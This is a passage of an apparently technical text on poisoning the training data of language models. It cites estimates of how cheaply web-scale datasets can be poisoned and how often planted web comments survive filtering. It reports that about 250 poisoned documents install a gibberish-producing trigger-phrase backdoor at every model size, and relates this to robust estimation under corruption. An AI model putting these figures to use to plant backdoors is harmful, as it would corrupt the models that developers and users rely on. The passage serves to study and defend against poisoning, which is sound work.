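Deliberate attacks on web-scale data involve much smaller shares. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would reach a language model's training data. About 3.4% of pages have comments, 72% of planted comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of those survive filtering. The product of these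 rates is 0.13%, so even an attacker who tried every page would reach only about one document in 750.

An attack can succeed with a small share of poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents included.

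The attacker's budget is thus better described as a number of points than as a share of the data, so ε falls as the dataset grows. Undefended logistic regression is also vulnerable to a fixed number, since 2d added points can reduce its slopes to almost zero at any sample size. A robust estimator's poisoning error instead depends on ε, which is 0.025% for 250 bad points in a million. Ignoring constants, an error of order ε is then 0.00025, far below the sampling error of 0.01 for 100 features, but an error of order √ε is 0.016, which still exceeds it.

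These figures assume that the clean data are informative in every direction. A backdoor violates this assumption because its trigger, like the rare mutation in the hospital example, appears in almost no clean documents. The attacker therefore supplies nearly all the evidence about the trigger, however large the dataset is.

Levels can also differ between sources within one dataset. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, let each point have its own probability of corruption, which the user needs to know only up to a constant factor and can often estimate from a source's past record. For the mean of bounded data, the best achievable squared error is of the order of the smallest value of

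1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of points with a corruption rate of at most t. Suppose 10,000 records come from a hospital with a rate of 1% and 90,000 from a website with a rate of 10%. Using everything gives about 0.01, and using only the hospital's records gives 0.0002. Discarding nine tenths of the data reduces the squared error by a factor of 50. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for linear regression, with a gap of √d between their upper and lower bounds, but they do not treat logistic regression.
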